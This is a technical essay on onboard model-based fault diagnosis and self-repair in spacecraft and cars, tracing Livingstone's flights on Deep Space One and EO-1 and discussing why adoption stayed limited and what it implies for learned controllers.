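# Onboard Model-Based Diagnosis and Self-Repair in Safety-Critical Systems: Why Adoption Has Been Limited and What That Means for Learned Controllers

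## Faults, fault protection and model-based diagnosis

Model-based diagnosis works out which parts of a machine have failed. A general reasoning program compares the machine's sensor readings with those a model of the machine predicts, then searches for broken parts that would explain the difference. The same program can be used on different machines by changing the model. In self-repair, software then uses the diagnosis to reconfigure the machine without waiting for a person, for instance by switching to a backup unit. It does not physically mend the broken part. NASA first flew model-based diagnosis on a spacecraft in 1999. Engineers already had other ways of coping with broken parts, most of them simpler, and a diagnosis program has to do better than those to be worth using.

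### Faults, symptoms and failures

NASA's draft *Fault Management Handbook* (2012) defines a failure as "the unacceptable performance of an intended function" and a fault as its physical or logical cause. For example, a jammed valve is a fault, and the resulting loss of engine thrust is a failure. Designers cannot rule out every fault, but they can often stop one from causing a failure. *A State Machine Architecture for Aerospace Vehicle Fault Protection* (Schulte, 2018) treats this as the whole purpose of fault protection. Some faults grow slowly enough to leave time to act, but *Model-based Diagnostics* (Roychoudhury and Daigle, 2016) points out that others are so severe that the system fails as soon as they occur.

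A symptom is the trace that a fault leaves in telemetry, the stream of measurements that a machine reports about itself. Symptoms can mislead because normal operation sometimes produces the same readings as a fault. *Autonomous System-Level Fault Diagnosis in Satellites using Housekeeping Telemetry* (Gizzi, Owens and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example in which a spacecraft's temperature twice rises past its limit. The first time, the craft is accelerating and its skin warms as expected. The second time, a battery has caught fire. Both events trigger the same alarm but need different responses.

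Fault protection is the set of onboard functions that detect faults and respond to them. NASA also uses the wider term fault management, and European agencies use the term fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR). Detection establishes that something unexpected has happened. Isolation narrows down the fault's location and overlaps with diagnosis, which covers both location and cause. Recovery restores the lost function or at least keeps the system under control. A false positive is a report of a fault that has not occurred, and a false negative is a failure to detect one that has.

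According to Schulte, spacecraft engineers usually isolate faults at design time rather than on board in real time. They decide in advance which fault a given symptom most likely indicates, and link that symptom directly to a response.

### Protection without onboard diagnosis

The simplest protection against faults is to carry spare hardware. With two identical computers, a disagreement reveals a fault but not which computer has it. With three, a voter can take the majority answer, so the system keeps working through any single fault even if nobody knows its cause. The extra computers add weight, use power and cost money, and voting does not protect against a design error that all three share. Voting also fails if a fault in one computer can spread to the others, so designers divide the hardware into fault containment regions, whose boundaries a fault should not cross. NASA's *Failure Tolerant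 Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (2024) lists the definition of these regions among the evidence the agency needs when it reviews the design of a crewed spacecraft.

Some missions cannot carry duplicate hardware. NASA's draft handbook describes spacecraft ranging from fully redundant to "single string", meaning they have no spares. It also calls for engineers to consider analytic redundancy, in which a calculation replaces a spare part. For example, software might estimate a failed sensor's reading from other instruments, which is a simple form of reasoning from a model.

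Most satellites rely mainly on limit checks with scripted responses. Software compares a reading with an upper and a lower limit, and runs a stored list of commands if the reading stays outside them for long enough. In Schulte's example, a vehicle's position must stay between 1 and 2.5 metres, and the software tolerates violations of up to a minute. A single stray data point at 0.75 minutes has no effect, but a sustained drop that begins at 1.75 minutes triggers the response at 2.75 minutes. The waiting period reduces false positives but delays the response to real faults by the length of the wait.

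Each check is simple, but a spacecraft needs many of them. Dawn, a NASA mission to the asteroid belt, carried more than 250 telemetry monitors and more than 250 command sequences, some of which could switch others on or off. Its engineers tracked them in a spreadsheet and, Schulte reports, needed a model checker (a program that searches a design exhaustively for logical errors) to confirm that the design as a whole was sound. Responses usually escalate. A unit first retries a command or reboots, then the subsystem switches to a spare, and finally the spacecraft switches to a full redundant set of hardware.

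If none of that works, the spacecraft enters safe mode. It stops its normal work, turns off whatever it can do without, points itself to get sunlight and keep its antenna usable, and waits for instructions. NASA's draft handbook calls this a change of goal, because the spacecraft gives up some aims to preserve the rest. The main advantage of safe mode is that it works without a diagnosis. The handbook says a safing response should protect the vehicle from loss of power or attitude (its orientation in space) regardless of the cause, even if engineers cannot think of a fault that would produce such a loss.

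NASA's Parker Solar Probe responds to the effects of critical faults without diagnosing their causes. It flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere and is out of contact with Earth during many of its closest passes, so controllers can't help it quickly. *Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (Jones, Fretz and colleagues, 2019) describes nine critical fault conditions and three safe modes. Seven of the nine, including a low battery, overheating and a tilt that threatens to bring sunlight past the heat shield, lead to the same safe mode. The designers define a critical fault as one that nobody has identified beforehand and that the craft does not diagnose in flight. When the software can trace a less serious fault to one subsystem, it applies a local fix and the mission continues. Jones and colleagues report that the probe had by then passed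 through the Sun's corona repeatedly, which is decent evidence that even a craft cut off from its controllers can do without detailed diagnosis, provided that it has spares and a safe state.

Sometimes no safe state exists. A spacecraft braking into orbit around a planet cannot pause, so it needs a fail-operational response, which completes the manoeuvre despite the fault. Schulte cites the Japanese Venus probe Akatsuki, which went into safe mode during orbit insertion and failed to enter orbit.

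Safe mode also leaves the diagnosis to people on the ground. Gizzi and colleagues note that after a fault no one foresaw, the craft sits idle and loses scientific data until controllers work out the problem and send the right commands. People are good at diagnosing a fault once they know something is wrong, but much worse at noticing it in the first place. Cobb, Yager and Jacobus (1999), in *Anytime Diagnosis Using Model-Based Methods for Satellite Diagnostics*, observe that many satellite faults develop slowly, while the controller has to stay alert over long periods to readings that are almost always normal.

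### The battery rules of Earth Observing One

NASA launched the Earth Observing One satellite (EO-1) in November 2000 to test imaging instruments. The satellite had scripted fault protection and later carried a model-based diagnosis program as an experiment. Hayden, Sweet and Shulman, who worked on the experiment, describe two layers of scripted protection in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*.

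The first layer runs on the satellite's main computer and consists of telemetry monitors, each of which generally checks a single reading. Four of them cover the power system. Monitor 50 checks the battery's state of charge. It issues a warning message after three consecutive readings below 85%, so that one corrupted reading does not raise an alarm. If the charge falls further, to between 30% and 70%, the monitor calls stored command sequence 19, which sheds electrical load and puts the satellite into safehold, its version of safe mode.

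The backup layer runs on a separate processor inside the power subsystem. Its limits are looser, so that it acts only if the main computer has not. When the battery voltage drops below 25.2 volts, the backup layer overwrites the state-of-charge figure with 50%, which falls inside the band that trips monitor 50 and so starts the load-shedding sequence. It uses this false reading because the power processor has no authority to turn off equipment in other subsystems and must get the main computer to do so. It also slows the charging of the battery and resets several battery parameters to their normal values.

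No step in this chain involves identifying the cause. A dying battery cell, a solar panel facing the wrong way and a heater left on by mistake would all produce the same sequence of events.

Hayden and colleagues credit the rules with several strengths. Engineers can write and inspect them easily, and operators can disable them one at a time. For example, one monitor trips when the satellite turns towards the Sun with its instrument covers open. That manoeuvre is harmless in the Earth's shadow, so the operators switch the monitor off before the turn and back on afterwards. Because there are two layers, some protection remains if the main computer's monitors malfunction.

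EO-1's monitors do not find root causes, so a single power fault can turn many indicators on the operators' display red. They also do not detect sensor failures. The display does not show whether two different faults could produce the same symptoms, which of the two is more likely, or when the problem began. The two layers can act at the same time and interfere with each other, so engineers had to check by hand that they did not. Development cost also limited how many monitors EO-1 carried.

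This list is not a neutral audit, because two of the three people who compiled it worked at NASA's Ames Research Center on the diagnosis program they later recommend. The third, Shulman, was technical lead of the EO-1 flight operations team and had to work with the rules. Most of the complaints concern explaining faults, but a satellite that sheds load at 70% charge survives whether or not anyone knows why the battery was low. The exceptions are undetected sensor failures and conflicts between the layers, either of which could cause a harmful action.

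### What model-based diagnosis promised

Ames supplied Livingstone 2, the successor to the program that flew in 1999. Hayden, Sweet and Christa, in *Livingstone Model-Based Diagnosis of Earth Observing One*, divide it into an inference engine, which is the same for every vehicle, and a model, which engineers write for each one. The model lists the components, how they connect, and the modes each can be in, such as open, closed or stuck closed. The engine uses the commands sent to the satellite to predict what the sensors should show. If the readings differ from the prediction, the engine looks for a candidate diagnosis, which is a set of component modes that fits both the commands and the readings.

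In one test of Livingstone 2, a satellite commanded its camera cover to open, but neither of the cover's two position indicators showed it opening. The software returned two possible diagnoses, that the cover was stuck closed or that both indicators had failed, and ranked the stuck cover as more likely because it required only one fault. If the motor that moves the cover has instead lost its power supply, Livingstone 2 identifies the supply as faulty rather than the cover, which would have worked with power. A limit check on the cover's position could not distinguish a stuck cover from failed indicators or a lost power supply.

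One hope for this design was that it would save money, since every vehicle would use the same engine, which was the expensive part. Struss, in a handbook chapter on model-based systems, extends the idea to the models, which engineers would assemble from a library of reusable parts. Another hope was that the software would report root causes instead of a screen full of alarms.

The last hope was that model-based diagnosis would handle combinations of faults that nobody had thought of. Engineers usually plan fault protection from a failure modes and effects analysis, a table that lists how each component could fail and what would follow. Jones and colleagues, who relied heavily on such a table for the Parker Solar Probe, concede that it does not capture failures that happen in combination. A diagnosis engine puts combinations together as it needs them, but only from the modes in its model.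 The EO-1 model gave some components a catch-all "unknown fault" mode, which lets the engine flag a novel breakdown without explaining it.

The vision for adding automatic recovery to diagnosis was that machines would repair themselves and spacecraft would continue their missions while parts of them were failing. In *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, Kurien and Moreno (2010) recall this vision from their years working on Livingstone. But EO-1 had almost no spare hardware to recover with, so the experimenters left the recovery half of the system on the ground.

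### Learned controllers

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules that an engineer wrote. It is usually a neural network, a program with many numerical settings that are adjusted during training. It fails differently from a valve or a battery. Its hardware may be in perfect order while it steers badly because it has met a situation unlike those in its training, and no one can list its failure modes component by component. Engineers therefore tend to guard it from outside. A run-time monitor is software that checks during operation whether the controller is behaving acceptably, and a fallback is a simpler controller or manoeuvre that takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. This arrangement is closer to a limit check and safe mode than to model-based diagnosis. Learning can also be used for diagnosis. Gizzi and colleagues built a system that uses a neural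 network to trace satellite faults, but it does not control anything.

### The adoption question

Kurien and Moreno reported in 2010 that no spacecraft project had adopted Livingstone for operations or flown it again after the experiments, and that they knew of none that had adopted any other model-based diagnosis technology. Later accounts suggest that little changed over the next decade. In 2018 Schulte called onboard diagnosis untypical of space missions, though he named the attitude control system of the Saturn probe Cassini as one of the few systems that diagnosed faults in flight. This need not contradict Kurien and Moreno, who count only systems with a generic engine and a separate model. In 2022 Gizzi and colleagues still described basic limit checking as the most widely used approach on satellites. Meanwhile, aircraft and car makers put related methods into service. There are four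 competing explanations for this record.

Kurien and Moreno attribute the limited adoption to low net value. They estimated the maximum value a perfect onboard system could have had for a mission already flown, then considered how much of that a real system would deliver. They concluded that their earlier expectations had rested on wrong assumptions. Their conclusion is more credible because they had helped to fly the technology and had good reason to hope for a better answer.

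Another explanation is weak engineering organisation. NASA held a workshop on fault management in April 2008, after a study of five missions found that four had overrun significantly because they underestimated its complexity. *NASA Spacecraft Fault Management Workshop Results* attributes the problems to "a lack of emphasis and discipline", with unclear ownership of the work among the causes, and says technology was not the limit. The workshop covered fault management of every kind, so applying its conclusion to diagnosis engines requires assuming that projects that struggled to staff and plan ordinary fault protection could not have taken on an unfamiliar kind.

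The third candidate explanation is that model-based diagnosis is hard to verify. NASA's *Improving Fault Management for Spaceflight Missions* (2009) reports pervasive verification and validation problems even in conventional systems, where engineers can at least read every rule. When an engine composes its diagnoses during flight, engineers have no equivalent list to read beforehand. A decision at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the Parker Solar Probe, suggests how much a proven record matters. According to Schulte, the laboratory compared its usual rules with a state-machine system, which represents the spacecraft as a diagram of states and transitions, and found that both could express all the protection it wanted. The state machines had several advantages, including ease of review, but the laboratory kept the rules because of their long history in flight.

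The remaining explanation is that the tools were not good enough. Livingstone 2 could work only with discrete values such as on and off, so Hayden and colleagues left out of the model the satellite's attitude control and power systems, which behave continuously. Livingstone 2 could not have replaced the battery rules because the model did not include the battery.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different things about what would have led to wider adoption. Better diagnosis engines would have helped if the tools were the problem, but would have made little difference if even a perfect diagnosis was worth less to a mission than it cost.

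## How a diagnosis engine finds faults and chooses repairs

Livingstone, the NASA software that flew in 1999, does two jobs with one model. Mode identification works out the state of each component, and mode reconfiguration looks for commands that restore lost function. Both search through a very large number of combinations. Whether better tools would have led to wider adoption depends partly on how well these searches work and partly on things a search can't supply, such as sensors and spare hardware.

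### The model

Besides modes and connections, a model contains constraints, which are rules for how a component behaves in each mode. Williams and Nayak (1996), in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, give the example of a valve driver, the electronic unit that passes commands to a valve. It can be on, off, failed, or in a "resettable" state that a reset command clears. The driver passes an "open" command to the valve when it is on and outputs nothing when it is off. Both commands and failures can move the driver from one mode to another. Failures can happen without a command, and engineers assign them probabilities.

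Engineers write these rules one component at a time, so the valve's rules do not cover the driver's faults. But the valve gets its commands through the driver, so the software can infer that a healthy valve will stay shut if its driver is off.

Livingstone's models reduce each numerical sensor reading to one of a few values, such as low, nominal or high. Each constraint then becomes a simple logical statement that a computer can check quickly. The coarse values also let engineers keep the same model when they swap a thruster valve for one that produces more thrust, because only the meaning of "nominal" changes (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998, *The New Millennium Remote Agent*). The drawback is that somebody has to set the boundary between nominal and low.

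### From a wrong reading to candidate diagnoses

Suppose a motor opens the cover of an instrument on a satellite. A power supply feeds the motor, a position sensor reads whether the cover is open or closed, and a power sensor reads whether the supply is on. The flight software commands the cover to open, but the position sensor still reads closed.

If the supply, the cover mechanism and the position sensor all work, the cover should open and the sensor should read open. The actual reading contradicts this prediction, so at least one of the three has failed. A set of components that cannot all be working is called a conflict.

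Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, gave this reasoning a general form. He describes a machine by its set of components, by a system description SD (logical sentences about how working components behave) and by the observations OBS. The statement AB(c) means that component c is abnormal. A diagnosis is then a minimal set Δ of components for which

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c is in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c is not in Δ}

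is consistent. In other words, if everything in Δ is broken and everything else works, the observations contradict nothing. Minimal means that no smaller part of Δ would also do. Without that condition the engine could always answer that every component had failed.

Reiter also proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict. An engine only needs to find the minimal conflicts, those with no smaller conflict inside them, and *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) still starts from the same property. The cover example has only one conflict so far, with three members, so there are three diagnoses, each with a single faulty component.

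Reiter's example has two conflicts. A one-bit adder with five logic gates receives the inputs 1, 0 and 1. It should return a sum bit of 0 and a carry bit of 1, but it returns a sum bit of 1 and a carry bit of 0. The sum bit depends on gates X1 and X2, so at least one of those has failed. The carry bit depends on X1, A2 and O1, so at least one of those has failed too. A fault in X1 alone would explain both errors. Otherwise, X2 must have failed together with either A2 or O1.

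Normal readings can also narrow the list of possible faults. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) illustrates this with a circuit of three multipliers and two adders, in which one output reads 10 instead of 12 and the other correctly reads 12. Based on the wrong output alone, any of three components could be the only faulty one, including a multiplier that feeds both outputs. But if that multiplier were the only fault, the second output would also read 10. The correct reading therefore rules it out as the sole cause, whereas a limit check would only have shown that the second output was normal.

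### Searching without trying everything

If each component can be working or broken, the number of combinations doubles with every added component. De Kleer and Williams's circuit has five components and 32 combinations. A machine with 80 such components would have about 10²⁴. Livingstone's model of a simulated spacecraft had 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each, which allows up to about 10⁴³ combinations.

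Livingstone examines very few of the possible combinations. It starts with the most probable one, in which every component has responded correctly to its commands. If that combination contradicts the readings, Livingstone identifies the conflict. It then generates only combinations that change at least one member of the conflict, and checks the most probable of these against the readings. In the cover example, it would skip every combination whose only fault is in the radio.

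Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory gave Livingstone seven failures to handle in a simulation of a spacecraft entering orbit around Saturn. Williams and Nayak report that it checked between 4 and 16 combinations for each failure, which took 1.5 to 5.5 seconds on a workstation of the time. On standard test circuits with up to 3,512 components, it checked at most 140 combinations, although the slowest circuit took almost two minutes. The developers were testing their own program in simulation, but with counts this small, the size of the search is unlikely to have been the main obstacle to adoption.

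In all seven spacecraft scenarios, however, Livingstone was left with two or three leading candidates, and a faster search would not have narrowed them down. Williams and Nayak attribute this to a shortage of sensors, which is common on spacecraft because every sensor adds weight.

Livingstone is fast partly because it checks for contradictions with unit propagation, which repeatedly applies any rule that has only one possibility left. This method can miss contradictions, but Muscettola and colleagues argue that it is good enough for their models because these contain few if any feedback loops. A model with many loops would need extra rules or a slower method.

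### Ranking the candidates

Bayes' rule provides a way to rank candidates that fit the evidence. A candidate's probability after a reading is proportional to its probability before the reading (its prior) multiplied by the probability of that reading if the candidate is true. A candidate that contradicts the reading therefore drops to zero, while one that guarantees it keeps its full prior weight. The probability of the reading is harder to estimate when a candidate makes it possible but not certain, and Williams and Nayak left that problem to further research.

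Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability of failure is 0.002 for the cover mechanism, 0.001 for the power supply and 0.005 for the position sensor, and that each fault would always produce a reading of "closed". The priors add up to 0.008, so if there is only one fault, the probability is 62.5% (0.005/0.008) for a stuck sensor, 25% for a stuck cover and 12.5% for a failed power supply.

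The power sensor then reads "off". This sensor fails with probability 0.004, and for simplicity a failed one always reads "off". The new reading creates a second conflict, because the supply and the power sensor cannot both be working. A failed supply explains both readings by itself and keeps its weight of 0.001. A stuck cover now explains both readings only if the power sensor has also failed, so its weight falls to 0.002 × 0.004, or 0.000008. The weight of a stuck position sensor falls to 0.00002 for the same reason. The probability of a supply fault rises to about 97%.

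| Candidate | Prior | After "closed" | After "closed" and "off" | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position sensor stuck | 0.005 | 62.5% | 1.9% (with failed power sensor) | Ignore the sensor and use the instrument |
| Cover stuck | 0.002 | 25% | 0.8% (with failed power sensor) | Warm the mechanism and try again |
| Power supply failed | 0.001 | 12.5% | 97.3% | Switch to a backup supply and resend the command |

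Each candidate calls for a different repair, and the wrong repair can waste the observation. If the software ignores the position sensor when the supply has failed, the instrument photographs the inside of its closed cover. If it warms a cover that is already open, it uses power and time unnecessarily.

The ranking depends on the priors. If the position sensor's prior were 0.0005 instead of 0.005, the stuck cover would be the most likely candidate after the first reading, with a probability of 57%. Failure rates that low are hard to measure on one-of-a-kind hardware. Later evidence can correct a poor prior, but only if the right candidate is still on the list.

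That is not guaranteed, because Livingstone saves time by following only the likely histories of the machine. Suppose that after the first reading it had kept only the leading candidate, a stuck position sensor. When the power sensor read "off", the program would have had to add a new fault to that history. Because the power sensor is more likely to fail than the supply, the program would have concluded that both sensors had failed and never switched to the backup supply. Keeping more histories reduces this risk but needs more memory and computing time.

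### Choosing a recovery

Mode reconfiguration starts from a configuration goal, which describes what the machine should be doing, such as firing its main engine. The program looks for commands that would put the machine in a configuration that meets the goal, and picks the ones with the lowest penalty. Engineers set the penalties in advance to reflect power use, wear and actions that cannot be undone.

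Williams and Nayak illustrate this with a simplified version of Cassini's propulsion system, which has two main engines. Latch valves can open and close repeatedly, while pyro valves can change state only once. If the left engine overheats during a burn, several combinations of valves would feed the right engine instead. The preferred repair fires only the two pyro valves that the right engine needs and opens latch valves for the rest. In the seven simulated failures, Livingstone checked between 4 and 20 possible sets of commands and took 1.6 to 6.1 seconds.

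Williams and Nayak define a set of commands as acceptable only if it reaches the goal from every state the machine might be in. This rule is cautious, and it can exclude every repair when the diagnosis is ambiguous. After the first reading in the cover example, switching to the backup supply and resending the command would work if the supply had failed and would do no harm if only the position sensor were stuck, but it would not free a stuck cover. None of the three repairs qualifies while all three candidates remain possible.

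A diagnosis only needs to be precise enough to determine which repair to make. *Model-Based Diagnostics and Recovery* (Provan, 1999) works through three faults in a model of a rocket engine that has to deliver at least 75% of full thrust. If the nozzle has a minor leak or a pump has low output, the preferred repair is to raise the pressure of the liquid oxygen at the inlet. The software opens the valves of a redundant oxygen channel only when the pump has failed completely. An extra sensor that distinguished the leak from the weak pump would therefore not change what the software does.

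Recovery also needs spare hardware. After the complete pump failure, no sequence of commands would restore thrust without the redundant channel. Sometimes spare capacity in the remaining hardware is enough. If one thruster stuck shut on Deep Space One, the spacecraft that carried Livingstone in 1999, the attitude control software could manage with the others. Turns would take longer, so the mission plan would also have to change.

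Recovery also takes time. Livingstone searches only for commands that can reach the goal in a single step. In one version of Provan's engine, a valve needs three separate moves to go from closed to fully open, and someone or something has to put them in order. On Deep Space One, two other programs handled this, a planner that wrote plans and an executive that carried them out. Muscettola and colleagues expected the planner to take up to eight hours to produce a one-week plan.

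The spacecraft needs a safe state while it waits for a new plan, which Muscettola and colleagues call standby mode. The executive puts the spacecraft in standby when it can neither carry out nor repair the current plan. During a comet flyby, going into standby would mean losing all the science of the encounter, because the comet would be out of sight before the new plan was ready.

Repairing one device can also interrupt another, for example when the repair resets a control unit that both rely on. Livingstone therefore passed its repairs to the executive, which fitted them around the spacecraft's other activities.

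### Residuals and particle filters

Many faults first appear as a small change in a continuous quantity, such as a slight rise each week in the current a motor draws. Coarse values like low and nominal hide such changes until they are large. Control engineers use residuals instead. A residual is the difference between a measured value and the value a mathematical model predicts, so it should stay near zero while the machine is healthy.

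One way to get the prediction is to run a simulation, called an observer, alongside the machine and give it the same commands. At each step, the observer compares its output with the sensor readings and moves its estimate part of the way towards them. If this correction is too small, errors in the model build up and look like faults, but if it is too large, the simulation follows a faulty sensor and the residual disappears. The parity-space method instead combines the machine's equations to cancel out the quantities that can't be measured, leaving a relation between commands and sensor readings that should hold at every moment.

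Different faults disturb different residuals, and the pattern of disturbed residuals is the fault's signature. A discrete diagnosis program can also use residuals. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (Chanthery, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2019) describes software that treats each change of signature as an event and reasons about the sequence of events. Combining residuals with discrete diagnosis addresses one limit of the early engines, but it requires equations for every operating mode of the machine.

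A particle filter tracks modes and continuous quantities together. It keeps perhaps a thousand guesses, called particles, each with a mode for every component and a value for every quantity. The software simulates every particle one step forward, gives more weight to those that match the new readings, and replaces unlikely particles with copies of likely ones. This method can miss rare faults. If a fault has a probability of 0.001 at a given step, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 particles contains it when it occurs. Designers can put more particles into fault modes, but this leaves fewer for everything else.

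### Test commands

Designers usually choose a machine's sensors for control rather than diagnosis, so the readings often fit several faults. The engine can then request another measurement or use active diagnosis, which means sending a command whose result would differ depending on the fault.

De Kleer and Williams choose the next measurement that would leave the least entropy on average, where entropy measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities, in bits. After the first reading in the cover example, the three candidates have an entropy of 1.30 bits. A perfectly reliable power reading would leave 0.76 bits on average. A test picture would leave 0.34, because an image of the sky would show that the cover is open and the position sensor is stuck. The picture is the better test, but it requires switching on the instrument, while the power reading requires no extra step.

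Chanthery and colleagues tested active diagnosis on a laboratory copy of a satellite data network built by the manufacturer Thales Alenia Space. They studied a fault in which an instrument sends so much data that the network saturates and healthy instruments can no longer answer the computer's health checks. The software computes in advance a plan that closes and reopens the instruments' network ports and repeats the health check between these steps. Instrument 3 was at fault in both trials they report. The plan identified it correctly when the fault persisted, but wrongly identified instrument 1 when the fault was temporary. Chanthery and colleagues attribute the error to limitations of the prototype and the lack of observable signals on the network.

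Two trials are too few to give an error rate, but the wrong answer came from a system simple enough for engineers to check by hand. The method also scaled badly, with the structure from which the software derives its plans growing from 304 nodes for three instruments to 5,344 for four. The satellite has to suspend normal operation while the tests run, so it cannot use active diagnosis during a manoeuvre that cannot wait.

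Onboard testing is more attractive for faults that already stop the mission. According to Chanthery and colleagues, some faults trigger a reconfiguration of the whole satellite because the onboard software cannot identify the failed unit, and the satellite may then be unavailable for hours or days. Ground operators typically find the fault by switching off units one at a time. An onboard procedure could run the same tests sooner.

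### Doing the reasoning in advance

Some machines have too little time or memory for a search. *Temporal Decision Trees* (Console, Picardi and Theseider Dupré, 2003) gives the example of a diesel fuel line pressurized to more than 1,000 bar. If it leaks, the control unit may have to react within one turn of the engine, which takes 15 milliseconds at 4,000 revolutions per minute. The computers in cars also have to be cheap, which limits their memory.

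A diagnosis engine can run on a workstation during design instead of in the car. The engine works through a large set of possible readings and records the right recovery for each one. Another program condenses this table into a decision tree, a sequence of simple checks that ends in an action, and the car carries only the tree. A European research project tried this approach on a fuel injection system in the late 1990s.

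Console and colleagues add time to the tree. In one of their examples, two faults that need different actions produce the same sensor readings at first. Both eventually bring the reading to "very low", one at step 4 and the other at step 6. A tree that used only the first abnormal reading could not distinguish them. The temporal tree waits and checks again, but never beyond a deadline that engineers set for each fault.

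Compilation does the hard computation before the system is in use, when delays do no harm. Provan shows that finding recovery actions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and suggests computing all of them once in advance. Engineers can also inspect the finished tree, which matters when they have to certify it. But the tree covers only the situations that the design program considered. When many faults can occur together, it either becomes very large or leaves out some combinations. Muscettola and colleagues said they kept the search on board for this reason, since a long mission may meet more combinations of failures than anyone can list in advance.

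### Detectors that learn from telemetry

Learned detectors don't require engineers to write a model. A common type is a neural network trained on telemetry from normal operation to predict the next readings from previous ones. It raises an alarm when the prediction error passes a threshold. This error is a residual, calculated using the network instead of the equations. Another type learns to compress and reconstruct a set of readings, and treats poor reconstruction as a sign of trouble. Both can learn relationships between channels that no engineer wrote down, such as a temperature that normally follows a heater current with a certain delay.

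Because faults are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even when it catches most faults. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a detector raises an alarm in 90% of the hours that contain a fault and in 1% of normal hours. If one hour in 5,000 contains a fault, the detector produces about 50 false positives for each real fault, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are genuine. An operator could tolerate one false positive every four days, but a satellite that entered safe mode each time could not do its job. Tests on data with an unusually high share of faults make a detector look much better, so the false positive rate in normal operation is more informative than overall accuracy.

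A learned detector of this type also does not produce a diagnosis. It shows which channels have departed from their usual pattern, but it does not identify component modes, which a program needs to select repairs. In the cover example, it might flag the position reading after the command, but a simple rule could do that too. A network can learn to identify particular faults if its training data include them, but a reliable satellite provides few examples, so engineers have to simulate faults, which also requires a model. Learned detectors are more useful as an input to a diagnosis engine, where they could replace some of the fixed thresholds.

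### Where the inference fails

A badly chosen threshold can cause a wrong diagnosis even when the model is correct. Suppose the cover's power supply normally delivers 28 volts, and the software counts anything below 24 as "off". A heater switches on nearby, and the voltage dips to 23.8 just as the software takes its reading. The engine receives the same "off" that a dead supply would produce, and raises the probability of a supply fault to 97%. Reading a sensor at the wrong time causes similar errors. If the cover takes 20 seconds to open and the software reads the position sensor after 10, the engine will diagnose a fault in a healthy machine.

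Unmodelled interactions are harder to guard against. The calculation for the cover assumed that the position sensor and the power sensor fail independently. In a real satellite, both signals might pass through the same electronic converter, and a fault there could make one read "closed" and the other "off". If the converter fails with probability 0.001, the same as the supply, then a converter fault and a supply fault each have a probability of about 49% given these readings. An engine whose model leaves out the converter will still report 97% for the supply, because its calculation assumes that the model is complete. The catch-all mode for unknown faults would not help, because a known fault fits the readings perfectly.

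In their theory, De Kleer and Williams also assume that taking a measurement does not affect the device and that a component's behaviour does not change during the diagnosis. A loose connection that works every other time violates the second assumption. Livingstone's model can represent some intermittent faults as failures that clear by themselves, but engineers have to include those failures in the model.

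When the sensor readings fit more than one candidate diagnosis, the software must still choose an action. Console and colleagues let engineers rank actions by what they cover. If stopping the engine deals with both a fuel leak and a less serious loss of pressure, it is the rational choice when the control unit cannot tell the two apart, even though it may prove more than was necessary. On a spacecraft, the action that covers the most candidates is usually safe mode.

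## Flight experiments on spacecraft

NASA flew the Livingstone diagnosis software on Deep Space One in 1999, and Livingstone 2 on the EO-1 satellite in 2004 and 2005. In between, engineers prepared the software for two experimental spaceplanes, but it never flew on either. A diagnosis could lead to a command only on Deep Space One. In both missions, the only faults the software diagnosed correctly were ones engineers had simulated.

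### Remote Agent on Deep Space One

On Deep Space One, Livingstone was part of a system called Remote Agent, which also included the planner and the executive. Controllers gave Remote Agent goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours, and it worked out the individual commands.

NASA had selected Remote Agent as part of the spacecraft's main flight software. In March 1997, as Bernard, Dorais and colleagues recount in *Remote Agent Experiment* (2000), the project switched to software based on the Mars Pathfinder mission's and reduced Remote Agent to an experiment of at most six days. It also told Remote Agent's developers to keep contact with the flight team to a minimum, and the two groups had little contact until February 1999, three months before the experiment. The whole effort cost $8 million from 1995 to 1999, including $3 million after the change of plan.

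During the experiment, Remote Agent controlled the ion engine, the camera, the spacecraft's attitude and some of its power switches. A single command, from the ground or from the conventional fault protection on board, could turn it off. The developers set Remote Agent to respond to faults slightly earlier than the conventional fault protection. If Remote Agent failed to resolve a fault quickly enough, the conventional fault protection would shut it down and take over. The project therefore did not depend on Remote Agent for safety.

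The team couldn't count on a real failure during the experiment, so they simulated failures by feeding Remote Agent false sensor readings while the hardware worked normally. In one simulation, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. When repeated attempts to turn the camera off failed, Remote Agent wrote a new plan that left it on. In another, a device on the spacecraft's data network appeared to stop communicating, and Livingstone's remedy was to reset the device's network interface.

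The third simulated fault was a thruster valve stuck shut. From the error in the spacecraft's attitude, Livingstone could infer that one of two valves had failed, but not which one. This was still precise enough to choose a repair, and Livingstone recommended a different way of controlling attitude that would work in either case.

The experiment began on the morning of 17 May 1999. Remote Agent generated its first plan, handled the simulated camera fault and started the ion engine. At about 7 a.m. the next day, controllers noticed that it had not turned the engine off when it should have. The spacecraft was in no danger, and Remote Agent was still running, but it had stopped carrying out its plan. The controllers used Remote Agent to collect more information about the problem and then ended the run.

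The cause was a programming error in the executive. The developers had left out a safeguard to keep two parts of the program from interfering with each other when they ran at the same time. When the two parts reached a certain point in the wrong order, each waited for a signal from the other, and neither could continue. Bernard and colleagues report that this had never happened on the ground, despite thousands of opportunities. Livingstone did not cause the error and could not have diagnosed it, because its model covered the spacecraft's hardware, not Remote Agent's own code.

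The developers wrote a correction, but the project declined to send it to the spacecraft because there had not been enough time to test it. Overnight, the team instead designed a six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives, judging that the error was unlikely to recur in so short a time. This second run took place on 21 May and included three simulated failures.

Bernard and colleagues also found that Remote Agent's estimate of the ion engine's state had become wrong during this run, because a sensor reading was lost before it reached the software. The error was harmless. Resending each reading at regular intervals would have prevented it, but the team had considered that unnecessary for an experiment. They never found out why the reading was lost.

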